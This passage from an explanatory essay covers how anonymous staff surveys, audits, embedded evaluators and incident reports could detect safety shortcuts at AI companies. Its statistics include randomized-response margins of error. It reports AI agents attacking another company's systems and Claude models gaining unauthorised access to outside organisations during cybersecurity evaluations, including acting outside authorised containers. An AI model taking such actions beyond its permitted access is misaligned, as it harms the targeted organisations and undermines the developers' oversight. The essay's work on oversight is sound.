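so the estimate runs from 2.7% to 7.3%. In the unrelated question model, with the odds used in the athletics surveys, the expected share of yeses is 0.671 × 0.05 + 0.329 × 0.5, or 19.8%, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.198 × 0.802/360)/0.671 = 6.1 percentage points

That range includes zero. About 71 people would say yes, 59 of them to the harmless question. At a company with no shortcuts, the number of yeses would fall between 45 and 73 in 19 surveys out of 20, so the researcher could not use this format to distinguish a shortcut that 5% of staff know about from no shortcut.

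Both margins ignore that the 360 respondents are a large part of a small population. Correcting for this reduces the direct question's margin to 1.9 points but the other format's only to 6.0, because most of its error comes from the randomness the birthdays add, not from sampling. Neither margin accounts for non-response. Without any assumptions about the 70% of staff who did not respond, the true share could be anywhere from 1.5%, if the true answer is no for all of them, to 71.5%, if it is yes for all of them.

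A survey can miss a decision known to very few people, because all of them may fail to reply. If five people know and a random 30% of staff respond, the chance of hearing from at least one of the five is 83%. If only half of those who respond are willing to report what they know, the chance of getting at least one report falls to 56%. A single yes isn't proof that the decision was made, because respondents can make mistakes. If one in a hundred ticks the wrong box, 360 replies will contain three or four false reports.

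### Which format suits which question

The four questions about what respondents know should be direct and anonymous. Few people can answer yes, so the survey needs the precision of direct questions. It also needs the answers about permission to separate shortcuts from authorised exceptions.

If fear of retaliation is likely to silence most witnesses, hard garbling is the better choice, because the software stores some noes as yeses, so a stored yes doesn't prove that the respondent answered yes. With 72 of the 360 forms marked in advance, the margin of error would be 2.5 points, hardly more than for a direct question. But the survey would have to ask for a plain yes or no. If it also asked who had given permission, only the genuine witnesses could answer, and anyone reading the file could tell which yeses were real. Asking how many other people knew would create the same problem.

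The unrelated question model is suitable only for the sandbox question, and only if many people may have broken the rule. If 25% of staff ran a model outside the required sandbox and half of them would deny it when asked directly, the direct estimate would be about 12.5 points too low. The indirect format's margin of error would be 7.3 points, so it would be more accurate if everyone answered honestly. Hard garbling would be more precise here too, but employees would have to trust the software and accept that it records some innocent people as having confessed.

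### Checking the answers against events disclosed later

A researcher can check how candid respondents were by waiting for the company to disclose an event that some employees already knew about at the time of the survey, then looking at whether respondents had reported it. This is a better test than asking about a famous incident, because the event was still secret when people answered.

Several events in 2026 show why dates matter in such a survey. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it had found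 by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations dated back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, while collecting material for METR. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Reuters reported its disclosure in September in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

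| Event | When it happened | When the company identified it | When the public learned of it | Time for a survey to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Attack on July 16, OpenAI's role by July 30 | At most ten days |
| Three Claude incidents | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Probably short |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | September | A few weeks |
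| Filters off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | Perhaps April | August 14 | Perhaps four months |

A survey in May would almost certainly have missed the January incident, because Anthropic's account suggests that nobody there had recognised it by then. The filters are a more useful case. If Anthropic restored them in April because somebody had discovered the gap, some staff knew about it for months before the Risk Report of August 14 made it public, and a survey in June should have detected it.

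Suppose the invented company later reveals that 20 people knew of a similar gap when the survey took place. With 30% of staff replying, about six of them should have responded. If four answers match the event, the estimated candour is 67%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%. The researcher would need to combine several such events before using the result to correct an estimate. The survey must also record roughly when each event happened and what kind of safeguard it involved, so that the researcher can match answers to events.

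An incident doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, because a model can reach an outside system even when staff followed every instruction. Staff can also skip an isolation check without any model escaping. According to the list by Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the Claude incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then later walked that statement back. A misconfiguration may break an internal rule or be an honest mistake that no rule covered.

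Even the missing filters are not clearly a breach. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and for "sufficiently trusted users", instead of the safeguards it required for the general public. Whether contractors qualified is open to interpretation. In 2026 the company promised to maintain or improve its existing protections, including the classifiers, but said the specifics might change. Two employees who knew of the gap could honestly have disagreed about whether it was a shortcut, so the check should count everyone who reported the event, whichever "yes" answer they chose.

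A company can also compare the survey with its records of internal complaints. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and updates its board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it has substantiated them. In early 2026, it also introduced informal inquiries about possible violations. If 6 of the 360 respondents at the invented company said they had filed a report, about 20 people across the whole staff should have filed one. If the board's records showed far fewer, reports may have gone missing, or people who complain may have been unusually likely to answer the survey.

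### What auditors and embedded evaluators can observe

Auditors can examine documents and transcripts that a survey respondent can only remember. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will concern "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which makes it the closest existing counterpart to a survey of shortcuts. It is voluntary, and reviewers may struggle to detect a skipped step if nobody recorded that it was due.

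Outside experts can also judge the company's reasoning, which a yes-or-no survey cannot do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Poor support for a conclusion counts as a shortcut only if a rule sets a standard of evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of any Risk Report but had not done so for the August one, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

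Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can follow decisions as people make them. The METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News reports that Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications but can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

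OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An independent survey could publish how many employees reported a shortcut without the company confirming each case, though Apollo is better placed to find out whether any of those reports were correct.

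In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document that contains a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Evaluators may depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

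### What incident reports cover

Incident reports have a firmer legal basis but cover a narrower range of events. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days of discovering them. These are mainly incidents involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A skipped evaluation that hurt nobody would not normally qualify. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so researchers could seldom use them to check a survey.

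Federal reporting remains a proposal. Anthropic drafted a bill that would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to notify the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but after criticism Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite that part. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still presented principles for legislation alongside steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

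A company with no legal duty to answer can decline to give even a count. In a letter of September 2, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Employees could report the cases they knew of, but a complete count would have to come from the company's logs. A count from logs could also miss cases, as happened with the transcripts that Anthropic's scan missed.

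### Gaming by employees and employers

Employees who want AI development to slow down could agree to report shortcuts that never happened. Since only 18 yeses produce an estimate of 5%, another 18 would double it. Loyal employees could just as easily agree to say no. One-time links stop people from answering repeatedly, but nothing in an anonymous survey stops them from lying. A question about an event that cannot have happened, such as a redaction in a Risk Report that the company never published, would catch careless answers and some of the more reckless false reports. Somebody with inside knowledge would know to answer no. For a serious claim, the researcher should therefore look for separate reports from people in different roles, or ask an embedded evaluator to check the records.

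An employer could influence the result more subtly. Managers might remind staff about confidentiality on the day the survey opens, or hold a meeting about how well the company follows its rules. The agreement with the company should specify what it may tell employees. More seriously, the company might rewrite its rules to forbid less. A company that made no firm public commitments would have none to break, and might look better than one that made many and kept most of them. Publishing the number of required steps alongside the number skipped would expose this tactic. The researcher could also ask every company about the same few specific acts, such as testing an earlier version of a model than the one it released, and report these separately from shortcuts.

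### Trade secrets and dismissal

A company can reasonably object that answers might reveal how it trains or protects its models. The five questions need no technical details, and the company's lawyers could check them for secrets before the survey begins, but the lawyers should not be able to remove a question because the answer might embarrass the company. OpenAI has accepted a similar limit with Apollo. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

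Before the survey opens, the company should state in writing that taking part does not breach any confidentiality agreement and that it will not try to identify respondents. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. Some employees may therefore hesitate to answer, even from a private device.

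Monitoring makes such a survey harder. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work by the time its models can automate research, and to use AI to search them for problems including security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders". A company that guards dangerous technology has good reasons for such logs, but they make it essential to keep survey invitations and answers off the company's systems.

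### Why the results should not become a ranking

The survey would be weak evidence of which company is worst, though journalists and competitors would want to know. Suppose 360 people reply at each of two companies, and 5% report a shortcut at one and 8% at the other. The difference is 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.6, so it could be due to chance even if employees at both had been equally willing to reply. The companies also have different rules, and their employees have different reasons to keep quiet. If a ranking affected sales or share prices, employees who own shares would have another reason to answer no.

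The researcher can publish each company's results alongside its rules and response rates, without a combined score. Others could still use the results to rank the companies. For a similar reason, AIWI promised not to compare companies in its survey. A safer first attempt would survey one company that agreed to publication in advance, then repeat the same questions a year later. The comparison over time would have to exclude questions about rules that had changed.

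The table assumes that the survey covers all three groups of insiders, gets about 360 replies and follows up with people who did not respond.

| Quantity | How well a survey could estimate it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who know the safety rules and reporting channels | Well | Most people can answer and have little to hide |
| Share of staff whose work lets them observe a given safety step | Well | The question is harmless, though people may misjudge what they could have noticed |
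| Share of staff who know of a shortcut | Roughly | Silence and non-response matter more than sampling error |
| Share of staff who ran a model outside a required sandbox | Roughly, if it is common | Indirect questions are imprecise, and some people broke the rule unknowingly |
| Share of required steps that staff skipped | Roughly, as a minimum | Some skipped steps have no witness who will report them |
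| Change in shortcuts from one year to the next | Roughly, if the rules stay the same | Candour and response may change too |
| Number of shortcuts known to only one or two people | Not at all | They may not reply, and a few mistaken answers look the same |
| Incidents that nobody inside has noticed | Not at all | Respondents cannot report them |
| How much a shortcut increased the risk of a catastrophe | Not at all | This requires technical evidence |
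| Which company is the safest | Not at all | Rules, candour and response differ between companies |
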